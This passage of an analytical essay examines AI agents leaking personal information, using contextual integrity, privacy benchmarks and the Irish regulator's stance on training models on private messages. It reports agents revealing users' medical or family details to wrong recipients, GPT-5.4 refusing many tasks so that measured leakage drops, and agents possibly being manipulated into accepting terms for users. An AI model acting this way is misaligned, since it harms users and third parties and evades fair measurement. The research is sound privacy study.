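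Section 6103 is much closer than the Privacy Act to a norm in Nissenbaum's sense because it specifies the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. Officials can describe almost any purpose as law enforcement, but they cannot as easily claim to have supplied an address when they did not. However, lawmakers have to write such a rule for each kind of record before anyone wants to misuse it, and no equivalent rule protected Medicaid patients.

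## AI agents that carry information from one task to another

An AI agent may pass on a personal fact without anyone choosing to send it, whereas officials chose to send Medicaid patients' addresses to ICE. An agent with access to someone's email, calendar and files searches them for whatever a task requires, and may put some of what it finds into a message to the wrong person. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens, and many use contextual integrity to define a failure.

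### A medical appointment in a message to a client

Suppose a consultant asks her agent to move Thursday's meeting with a client. The agent sees in her calendar that she has an appointment at a cancer clinic on Thursday and is free on Friday at ten. It tells the client that she has an oncology appointment and would prefer to meet on Friday at ten. The client agrees, so the agent has done what she asked.

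| Parameter | The agent's message | An ordinary message about a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Consultant | Consultant |
| Sender | Agent, for the consultant | Consultant or her assistant |
| Recipient | Client | Client |
| Type of information | Her medical appointment | When she is free |
| Transmission principle | Without asking her | At her discretion |

The main error is in the type of information the agent shared. Clients and consultants routinely write to each other about dates, often through assistants, but a client normally learns only that the consultant is busy. The agent could properly tell the consultant's husband about the appointment, or a friend who is driving her to the clinic. It could even tell the client if the consultant had told it to explain. The agent therefore can't solve the problem by always treating the appointment as secret.

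The company running the agent could say that its purpose never changed, as with the pharmacy customer's holiday booking. Data minimisation is again the better legal objection, because the client did not need to know about the clinic.

The sender and recipient are also less obvious than the table suggests. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) describes a discussion with Nissenbaum and others about how the word "agent" can hide who is acting and whose interests they serve. The company also receives the appointment if its servers process the calendar, and the client may have his own agent that reads the reply.

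### From written scenarios to working agents

Early tests mostly gave a language model a short scenario and examined its response. In ConfAIde, one of the first, GPT-4 leaked confidential information in 22% of scenarios involving several parties, compared with 95% for the older GPT-3.5, as its lead author reports in *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (Mireshghallah, 2025). *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes two later tests. PrivacyLens compared what models said about privacy norms with what they did when using tools, and CI-Bench used 44,000 artificial dialogues and emails.

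In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents that work across several applications. Their benchmark, AgentCIBench, has 117 scenarios set in six applications, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. Each scenario contains an everyday request, a list of items the agent's output must include and a list of those it must leave out. On average, the agents included everything necessary in 68.8% of scenarios and leaked something in 67.9%. Twelve of the 15 leaked something in more than half of the scenarios.

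An agent can get a low leakage rate by refusing tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, but it refused 41.9% of them. Goel and Gurevych therefore divide the leakage rate by the share of scenarios an agent attempted, which gives 32.4% for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14.0% of the scenarios it attempted and refused almost none. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including what the task required, but it leaked in 98.3% of scenarios.

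Claude Opus 4.7 leaked private items most often when they sat next to relevant ones, as the clinic appointment does in the consultant's calendar. It leaked in a third of those scenarios, compared with about a tenth of scenarios with a vague request or an unsuitable recipient.

In the main test, agents received the contents of the applications as text and produced a single output. Goel and Gurevych also had two of the more careful agents click through the live applications. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced an output, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. The samples are small, but they don't suggest that agents are more careful in live applications. In one run, an agent exposed medical information while trying to change a calendar and then failed to make the change, so a test that scored only completed tasks would have missed the leak.

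Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in AgentCIScope, which has 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. They paired eight models with four agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools) to make 12 agents. The agents completed 93.8% to 99.3% of the tasks but leaked information in 32.5% to 94.4%. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest leak rate in Anthropic's framework, Claude Code, but leaked information in 43.6% of tasks in another framework, OpenClaw. A company that wants an agent that protects information therefore has to test the whole product as well as the model.

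Guo and colleagues ran every task five times. If a leak in any of the five runs counts as a failure, the rates rise by 4 to 19 percentage points, so an agent that kept the consultant's appointment private once might still reveal it another time.

The agents protected some types of information much better than others. They leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time and US Social Security numbers 29.4%, but booking details 76.5% and personal preferences 84.7%. They also broke health privacy rules less often than general data protection rules. This may not help the consultant much, because her appointment is both a booking and a medical fact, and agents leaked more often from the calendar than from any other application. This pattern suggests that agents are better at recognising information widely considered sensitive than at judging whether a particular person should receive it.

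Neither test measures how often agents leak information in daily use. Goel and Gurevych used an automated search that favoured scenarios in which trial agents completed the task and leaked information. Guo and colleagues worded requests to encourage oversharing, such as asking for a briefing that readers could understand without other documents, and kept only tasks on which a trial agent had leaked. The results are much better for comparing agents than for estimating the risk to an ordinary user.

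### Leaks over a series of tasks

An agent that is used regularly has many chances to make a mistake. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrivacyBench, a set of 986 sequences with about six tasks each. New emails, notes and calendar entries arrive between tasks, and each sensitive fact has a list, hidden from the agents, of the people who are allowed to know it.

Depending on the model, agents had no detected violation in 68.1% to 89.5% of single tasks, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. That drop is about what would be expected if each task were a separate chance to leak. An agent that avoids violations on 89.5% of tasks would get through six in a row without one about 51% of the time (0.895⁶ ≈ 0.51). Gemini 3.8 Flash also leaked at similar rates early and late in a sequence. So agents do not seem to become much more likely to leak as a sequence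 goes on, but even one that leaks on few tasks will probably leak something if a person uses it every day.

An agent can leave out a sensitive fact and still reveal it. In a pilot study by Staab and colleagues, an agent wrote a meeting agenda that mentioned deviations from procedure and remedial action. The recipient could work out from this that he was the subject of a confidential audit. Similarly, the consultant's agent could leave out the word "oncology" but name a hospital that the client knows treats only cancer.

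### Disclosure among agents

Agents also read what other agents write. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) put 2,533 agents on a simulated discussion site for 25 simulated days in *Got a Secret?*. Each agent represented an invented person and had that person's private profile. About 2,500 of the 111,209 posts and replies revealed something from a profile. Replies revealed profile information 12.8% of the time when they followed a reply that also did, and 1.6% of the time when they followed one that revealed none.

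Priyanshu and colleagues call this contagion, but the comparison did not control for the subject of the discussion, which might explain much of the effect. In the section for introductions, more than 16% of contributions revealed something, compared with under 2% in some technical sections. Two agents may reveal their users' jobs one after the other because the thread invites introductions, not because the second copied the first.

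The researchers' method of detecting disclosures also fits contextual integrity poorly. They gave a language model a single post and its author's profile but not the rest of the thread, which is needed to judge whether a detail was appropriate there. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that their counts are an upper bound. Still, few people would want their agent to discuss their mental health with strangers, even if the other agents were talking openly.

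In a separate experiment, one agent at a time used a frozen copy of the site. Some runs included added posts that made disclosure look normal. Telling the agent not to reveal private information cut the number of posts that revealed it from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o.

### Why agents break norms they can state

A model may correctly judge an information flow to be inappropriate when asked and still produce it. According to Mireshghallah, half of GPT-4's leaks in scenarios with several parties occurred even though it had acknowledged the need for privacy. PrivacyLens found a similar gap between models' answers and their actions.

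One plausible reason is that a question about privacy points the model to the information flow it should judge. If asked whether a client should hear about the consultant's cancer treatment, her agent would very likely say no. But nobody asks this when the agent is rescheduling the meeting. The appointment is one calendar entry among many, and giving a reason makes the message more polite. Completing the task also doesn't show that the agent kept information private. Without PrivacyFlow, 85.6% to 92.3% of the leaks in PrivacyBench occurred on tasks that the agent completed successfully.

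If this explanation is right, an agent should do better when it has to consider the recipient before writing. Goel and Gurevych told three models to name the recipient and the norms that applied to that person, then write the message. Average leakage on attempted scenarios fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. Two other detailed instructions worked about as well.

General reminders are less reliable. In PrivacyBench, an instruction to protect the user's privacy changed the share of safe tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly worse with it. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that asking a model for a specific judgment works better than a general instruction to protect privacy.

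PrivacyFlow, the defence that Staab and colleagues propose, makes this judgment a procedure:

1. The agent plans the task and records where each piece of information came from and why someone shared it.
2. It considers what each recipient already knows and could infer from the message.
3. It checks the planned flows against the norms of the original setting.
4. It carries out the plan, revises it, blocks it or asks the user.

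The share of sequences without a detected violation rose by 22 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model. Most of the remaining failures that the researchers examined began in the initial risk assessment or the planning. If the agent does not notice at the start that the appointment is sensitive, the later checks have little basis for catching a violation. With the procedure, Gemini 3.8 Flash also took almost four times as long.

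### What privacy costs in usefulness

The tests also measure whether agents do their job, because an agent could avoid leaks by never sending anything. The detailed instructions in AgentCIBench reduced leaks and made agents more useful. With the instruction about recipients, the share of scenarios in which agents included all the necessary information rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. Goel and Gurevych also tried a separate model that removed private details from finished messages. It cut leakage from 37.7% to 10.2%, but usefulness fell to 22.5% because the filter lacked information about what the task required.

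PrivacyFlow made agents less useful, lowering average usefulness from 0.970 to 0.942 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0.902 to 0.716 for DeepSeek V3.2. With PrivacyFlow, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 240 tasks that it had previously completed, and the procedure had also stopped a leak in only 26 of them. Most of the others failed because the agent left out a detail or used the wrong settings, so better planning might recover much of the lost usefulness without reducing privacy.

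Asking the user has a drawback that is harder to fix. If approved requests count as safe, GPT-5.4's share of sequences that were both private and reasonably useful rises from 69.9% to 98.2%. But it consulted the user on 89.4% of tasks, which removes much of the benefit of having an agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on about a quarter of tasks and improved from 67.8% to 79.9%. A model played the user and accepted most proposals. Real people might accept fewer, or might start approving requests without reading them.

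Tamber and colleagues tried to train models to make the judgment. They paid 599 online workers to compare pairs of agents' messages, mark leaks and omissions, and explain their choices. They then trained small models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that score well. Another model scored the responses and was given the workers' comments on the same scenario.

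This training cut leaks by Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small model, from 56.1% of responses to 28.6%, and omissions fell slightly too. The share of responses with neither fault rose from 19.1% to 32.6%, so about two thirds still had a fault. When the researchers instead used a scoring model trained on the workers' ratings, leaks fell about as far but omissions rose from 53.4% to 62.4%, so the model leaked less partly because it left out useful information. Without this training, OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 gave faultless responses 63.2% of the time, and 70.7% with a privacy instruction.

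### Enforcing norms outside the model

A model that follows norms most of the time may not be good enough for a clinic or a personnel department. In *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary program decides what the model may see. It checks every document against a policy written by an accountable person or body before the model sees the text. For example, a nurse's AI assistant can open a patient's record only if the policy allows nurses to see such records and the clinic has assigned that nurse to the patient.

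The researchers invented a clinic with 105 documents and 24 people who might ask for them. The program followed its policy in all 2,520 combinations of person and document, as expected, because it only applies fixed rules. The researchers then had language models label the documents in place of the human author. With these labels, the program allowed between 9 and 64 combinations that the policy refused, and refused between 26 and 100 that the policy allowed. The models were fairly good at describing how sensitive a document was but much worse at identifying who should receive it. When the same model labelled the documents five times, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed.

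Thornton and colleagues also gave models 214 information flows from court cases about American health privacy law. The most accurate model agreed with the courts on 87.8% of them, but it allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. Its high overall score came mostly from flows that the law permitted or did not cover.

This is a convincing case for fixed rules on who may open a record, but those rules would not have protected the consultant. She is allowed to see her own appointment, so her agent may fetch it, and Privacy Conductor does not check what the agent writes afterwards. A calendar that showed the agent only when she was free would have prevented the leak. That works for scheduling, but the agent would need to see more if she asked it to prepare her questions for the doctor.

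### Whether the tests measure contextual integrity

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on language models often uses the vocabulary of contextual integrity without applying the theory. They require a study to treat privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy, judge flows by real social norms, state all five parameters of each flow, and assess whether the norms themselves are legitimate.

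They examined nine earlier studies, including ConfAIde, PrivacyLens and CI-Bench. Seven stated the five parameters, but only CI-Bench treated privacy as appropriate flow. None met the requirements on social norms or legitimacy. Several used laws in place of norms, although photographing a stranger on a train can be legal and still violate that person's privacy. Others used survey answers, which record preferences and may conflict with a justified norm, such as a doctor's duty to report certain diseases.

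The 2026 tests do somewhat better on the first requirement:

| Test | Who or what decided which disclosures were wrong | Judges flows rather than secrecy | States all five parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCIBench | A model working from 28 requests written by the researchers, with spot checks | Mostly | No |
| AgentCIScope | Laws, a fixed list of sensitive types, and a model playing three people | Partly | All but the transmission principle |
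| PrivacyBench | A model that listed who may know each fact | Mostly | No |
| PrivacyAlign | Paid online workers | Mostly | All but the transmission principle |
| Simulated discussion site | A model that saw each post without its thread | No | No |

None of them meets the requirements on norms or legitimacy. The missing transmission principle also matters because it would record whether the consultant had told her agent to explain.

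In AgentCIBench, AgentCIScope and PrivacyBench, an agent can complete every task without revealing a protected fact to the wrong person. An agent that practised data minimisation, sharing only what each task required, would therefore get a perfect score without understanding any norms. Data minimisation usually gives the same answer as contextual integrity, but the two differ when a task needs a fact that the recipient should not have, and none of these tests includes such a case. For example, a recruiter might ask when a pregnant candidate's baby is due in order to set a start date. The answer would be useful for the task, but the recruiter should not have it.

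Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's last requirement seems too strict for a benchmark. A benchmark can test whether agents follow a norm without justifying the norm, as long as the researchers do not present the result as a full ethical verdict. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu allow for something similar when they suggest describing such studies as inspired by the theory.

### Whose norms the labels record

The source of the labels matters little for the oncology appointment, since almost anyone would object to that message. It matters more in one of Goel and Gurevych's live runs. The user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check her to-do list and send Nora the remaining items, because Nora wanted a status update. The agent sent all twelve, and the scoring counted four of them as leaks, including entries about a vet and a dry-cleaner. A careful assistant might have left those out, but sending them arguably followed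 the request. Whether this was a violation depends on who Nora is and how private the user considers her errands.

Guo and colleagues reduce such doubts by keeping a protected item only if a strict, a moderate and a relaxed persona all object to revealing it. This is a sensible way to select clear cases, but one model played all three personas, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people. Real people disagree fairly often. Two PrivacyAlign workers judging the same message agreed 78.4% of the time on whether it leaked information. Some of that disagreement is probably carelessness, and some reflects different norms.

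Researchers also disagree about whether better labels would be enough. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether contextual integrity needs to be revised, supplemented or replaced for agents. One instruction can lead an agent to act in several services, so it may be hard to tell in advance which context's norms apply. This is not much of a problem for the consultant's message, because the agent knows that the appointment came from a clinic and that it is writing to a client.

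The consultant can settle many doubtful cases about her own information by telling the agent what she is happy to share, which may include her illness. But her inbox also contains other people's secrets, such as an email in which her brother mentions his divorce, and her permission does not cover those. PrivacyFlow's rules block high-risk disclosures about other people, however useful they would be. This is a reasonable default because the agent can ask the consultant what she wants but usually has no way to ask her brother.

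## Private messages opened to AI agents and the Irish regulator's objection

The consultant's brother cannot tell her agent not to read his email about the divorce. The company that runs the agent may also want to train a model on that email, and he cannot object if he doesn't know about the training. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies had agreed to drop plans for this kind of training.

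### What the DPC announced

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) followed several weeks of talks with global technology companies that the DPC supervises as lead regulator. Users can connect an AI agent, or another tool that personalises its answers, to their email and direct messages. Several companies had planned to train their models on data extracted from these accounts through the tools. The DPC told them that this would be "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and would not comply with the GDPR. The companies then gave "clear commitments" that the training will not happen. The DPC said it would ensure that they honour these commitments and would take further action if necessary.

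Much of the DPC's concern was for people who send messages to users of AI agents. These senders probably don't know that the recipient uses an agent or that it may process their messages.

The DPC was less absolute about special category data. Companies may not train on such data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", which only restates the law. Several have promised not to train on it, but talks on this point continue.

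Neither the DPC nor Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* named the companies, and none of them seems to have responded publicly by 5 December. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what each company had planned, including whether it wanted whole messages or only the agent's summaries of them.

The scope of the commitments is also unclear. If the consultant tells her agent that her brother is getting divorced and asks for help with a kind reply, the same fact reaches the company through her instruction rather than her inbox. The DPC did not say whether companies may train on such instructions. It reminded people that they can opt out of AI training, but her brother's opt-out would not cover her account.

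The statement covers only training, and the DPC is still assessing other uses of agents with its European counterparts. Companies can also use the same connection for advertising. Google will target ads using Gmail and Photos data if a user turns on its Personal Intelligence feature, according to *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* (Sattelberg, 2026). The DPC has not said whether Google was one of the companies it dealt with.

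### One email, two purposes

Suppose the consultant asks her agent to find a weekend when she can visit her brother, and one company provides both the agent and her email. The agent finds the message in which he mentions the divorce and says he has the children every other weekend, and it suggests a date when they will be with him. The company would also like to train a model on the message. It originally held the message to deliver and store her email, so Article 6(4) requires it to compare each new use with that purpose:

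| Factor | Finding a weekend | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Link with the original purpose | Close, since she uses email to make plans | Weak, since an email service can work without it |
| Context | He wrote to her, and she asked for help | He wrote to her, and neither asked for training |
| Nature of the data | Private family matters | The same |
| Consequences | Small if only she sees the result | The model might repeat the message to strangers |
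| Safeguards | Reading only relevant messages and asking before sending anything | Filtering and removing names, which may miss a lot |

The search for a weekend would probably pass, but the company must still limit it to what the task requires. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the Spanish regulator AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the whole list, but it could instead ask the organiser about that one employee.

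Training on the message would very probably fail. The safeguards that helped Meta with public posts work less well here, because anyone who knows the family could recognise the message even with the names removed, and the brother has no account from which to object.

A separate company that provides only the agent might avoid this comparison. It could say from the start that it collects messages both to carry out tasks and to train models, as a company that scrapes blogs can. It would still need a legal basis for each purpose. The consultant's consent covers only her own data, and her brother has no contract with the company, so for his data it would have to rely on legitimate interests. It has a good case for the task, which the agent cannot do without reading his message. For training, it would have to show that it needs private messages and that its interest outweighs the brother's, given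 that he had no reason to expect this use of his message. The DPC cited no article of the GDPR, so it is unclear whether it objected to the legal basis, on purpose limitation grounds, or both.

If he had mentioned depression instead of a divorce, the company would arguably need an exception under Article 9 even to find the weekend. He has not given explicit consent, and he did not make the information public by writing to his sister. A reading that strict might also stop an ordinary email service from storing his message, so regulators seem unlikely to adopt it. Article 9 is still a good reason for an agent not to search for health details it does not need for a task.

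An agent's memory is somewhere between the two purposes. The agent might keep a note of the divorce to plan later visits better. This helps the consultant, whereas training mainly helps the company. But her brother's message would then affect tasks that have nothing to do with him. The AEPD raises the same problem with a customer service agent that remembers past complaints to answer new ones, and asks whether the agent needs to remember who made the past complaints.

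### When an instruction is specific enough

When a user connects her email to an AI agent, the company that runs the agent cannot easily specify a purpose for processing her messages because it does not yet know what she will ask for. The UK regulator, the ICO, discussed this problem in a January 2026 report, which A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* notes is not formal guidance. The ICO warns in the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* that organisations may set purposes too broadly "in order to encompass all potential operations". Spain's regulator, the AEPD, adds that using an agent "is not a purpose in itself", so a company cannot solve the problem by stating that it processes messages to run its agent.

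The user's instruction can supply much of the missing detail about purpose. "Find a weekend when I can visit my brother" is more specific than most privacy policies, and the company can check the agent's searches against it. This works only if the agent collects messages after the instruction and because of it. If the agent copies the whole mailbox as soon as the user connects it, the only purpose at that moment is to help with whatever she may ask later. The ICO says organisations should not give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future".

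Some of the people the ICO consulted wanted agents to have broad access from the start because context helps agents learn and give more personal results. Others thought users should grant more access gradually, once an agent has proved reliable. Gradual access is easier to reconcile with purpose limitation, but an agent that must search the mailbox afresh for every task will be slower and may miss something.

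"Keep on top of my inbox" is much harder to treat as a specific purpose. It allows the agent to read everything, and a person who gives that instruction has not thought about each use that might follow. The agent could split the instruction into narrower tasks, such as answering invitations and listing unpaid bills, and ask the user to approve them. Each task would then have a purpose that someone could check. Users may still approve the list without reading it, as they might in the PrivacyFlow tests.

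Neither instruction covers training, because a user who asks for a weekend with her brother isn't doing so to improve a language model. If the company wants a second purpose, it has to state and justify it separately. The ICO similarly wants a specified purpose for each stage of an agent's development and use.

An agent might accept a new purpose for its user's data. The AEPD warns that an agent could consent or enter into a contract for its user, by mistake or because someone has manipulated it. If the consultant's agent clicks "agree" on new terms that permit training, she has not made an informed choice.

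### Who answers for the agent

The ICO says an organisation cannot blame its agent for misusing data, because an agent is not a legal entity. Even an organisation that cannot fully control its agent still decides whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. The ICO also doubts that members of the public know enough to govern an agent themselves, which puts more of the responsibility on suppliers.

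The legal roles are still difficult to assign because the same agent may handle the consultant's business and personal messages within a minute of each other. When she uses the agent to answer clients, she is acting as a business and is the controller for their data. Under the AEPD's analysis, a company that provides the agent as a service is then her processor and may act only for her purposes. When she uses it to plan a visit to her brother, the household exemption covers her but not the company.

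A company that trains its own model on the messages decides why and how to use them, so it is a controller for that use, whatever its role was before. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives retraining language models as an example of a purpose unrelated to the original controller's. It accepts that such reuse may sometimes be lawful, but a business that hires an agent service must check the contract for it and assess the risk. The business must also tell people about any new purpose before using their data for it.

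The AEPD's guidelines do not cover agents used at home or the development of language models. Much of the DPC's statement concerns the combination of the two, so regulators have given more help to businesses that use agents than to companies that offer them to the public.

### The person who wrote the message

Contextual integrity leads to the same conclusion about training without comparing the company's purposes. The brother is the sender and subject of the message, and his sister is the recipient. He wrote it on the understanding that she would treat it with some discretion. When the company trains on the message, it becomes a recipient for its own purposes, and anyone who uses the model may become one too. The consultant cannot agree to this for him, just as the host of a birthday party could not agree to let Everalbum use a guest's face.

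Training on private messages has nothing to do with the exchange between brother and sister, unlike spam filtering, which the company could cite as evidence that machines have read people's email for years. A spam filter helps a message reach its recipient, and an agent that finds a weekend helps the sister act on the message, so both serve the exchange. Some correspondents may dislike even these uses, and the norms for agents are too new to be certain about. If people came to expect training, they might write less openly to anyone who uses an agent, which would damage the relationships that private messages exist to support.

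The argument is weaker if the brother uses the same service and has himself agreed to training. He could hardly complain that the company used his message, but his wife still could, because the message is also about her. A company could rarely get consent from everyone concerned in private correspondence.

Even informing them all would be difficult. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when an organisation uses data about people without their knowledge, and says the duty to be open applies even if the organisation has no direct relationship with them. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, quotes the DPC as insisting that "no amount of post-processing transparency" can replace informing people beforehand. The consultant could mention her agent in the emails she sends, but someone writing to her for the first time would not have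 seen the notice. The GDPR exempts companies from informing people when this would take disproportionate effort. A regulator might accept that exemption when an agent reads messages to find a weekend. It is a poor justification for training, because a company that cannot reach the people it affects could choose not to train on their messages.

### Enforcement by negotiation

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) obtained the commitments through supervision, which it keeps separate from complaints and formal inquiries. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, describes supervision as a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox". Companies show the DPC their plans and risk assessments before they launch a product, and the DPC recommends changes.

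Between 2021 and 2025 the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services in this way, from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Woollacott reports that 72% of the supervision function's decisions involved transparency problems. AI accounted for one in 35 engagements in 2021 and one in four in 2025, according to Gazette.ie's *GDPR remains ‘fundamental’ to AI regulation*.

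Formal enforcement is much rarer and slower:

| The DPC's work | Figure |
|---|---|
| Supervision engagements in 2025 | 1,222 |
| Of these, with multinational technology companies | 498 |
| Final decisions in 2025 | 10 |
| Formal inquiries still in progress at the end of 2025 | 87 |
| Complaints from May 2018 to 2020 still open in March 2026 | 111 |

The figures on engagements, decisions and inquiries come from the law firm Maples Group, and those on old complaints from The Irish Times (2026). According to Arthur Cox, another law firm, the DPC started 57% of its engagements with the multinationals, and the companies started the rest. These figures are not evidence that supervision works better, because an engagement may be a short discussion of a minor feature, while an inquiry can end in a fine of hundreds of millions of euros. Companies also appeal such fines, as TikTok is doing with one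 of €530 million and LinkedIn with one of €310 million.

Speed matters because a trained model is hard to correct. If the DPC had opened an inquiry and let the training go ahead, winning several years later might have been too late to help the people who wrote the messages. Instead, the DPC settled the matter with several companies at once, within weeks, before any of them could gain an advantage by going first. This is a strong argument for negotiation, and Meta's refusal to wait a few months in Cologne makes it stronger.

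Nobody outside the talks can follow the reasoning of the Data Protection Commission (DPC), because it did not explain which rule the training would break, or whether it would take the same view of a calendar, a shared document or messages from people who had all consented. In its *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), the DPC presented its approach to AI as a way of "delivering greater legal certainty". That is plausible for the companies in the talks, but a start-up in Lisbon building a similar agent has only a one-page statement to go on, and a court cannot review an analysis that the DPC has not published.

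The commitments are also hard for outsiders to check. A user who suspects a breach does not know whether the company made a commitment or how it was worded. The DPC can still open an inquiry if it finds a breach, but it would have to prove the GDPR violation that it has so far only asserted.

Courts may still rely on the statement, as the Cologne court did with the DPC's press release about Meta. That would help people like the consultant's brother, but the statement's reasoning would still be thin.

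The DPC could fix much of this without slowing down. It could publish the wording of the commitments, with trade secrets removed, and a few pages explaining how it applied the law. It could also ask the EDPB for an opinion on private messages that covers the compatibility of purposes, which the 2024 opinion on AI models left out.
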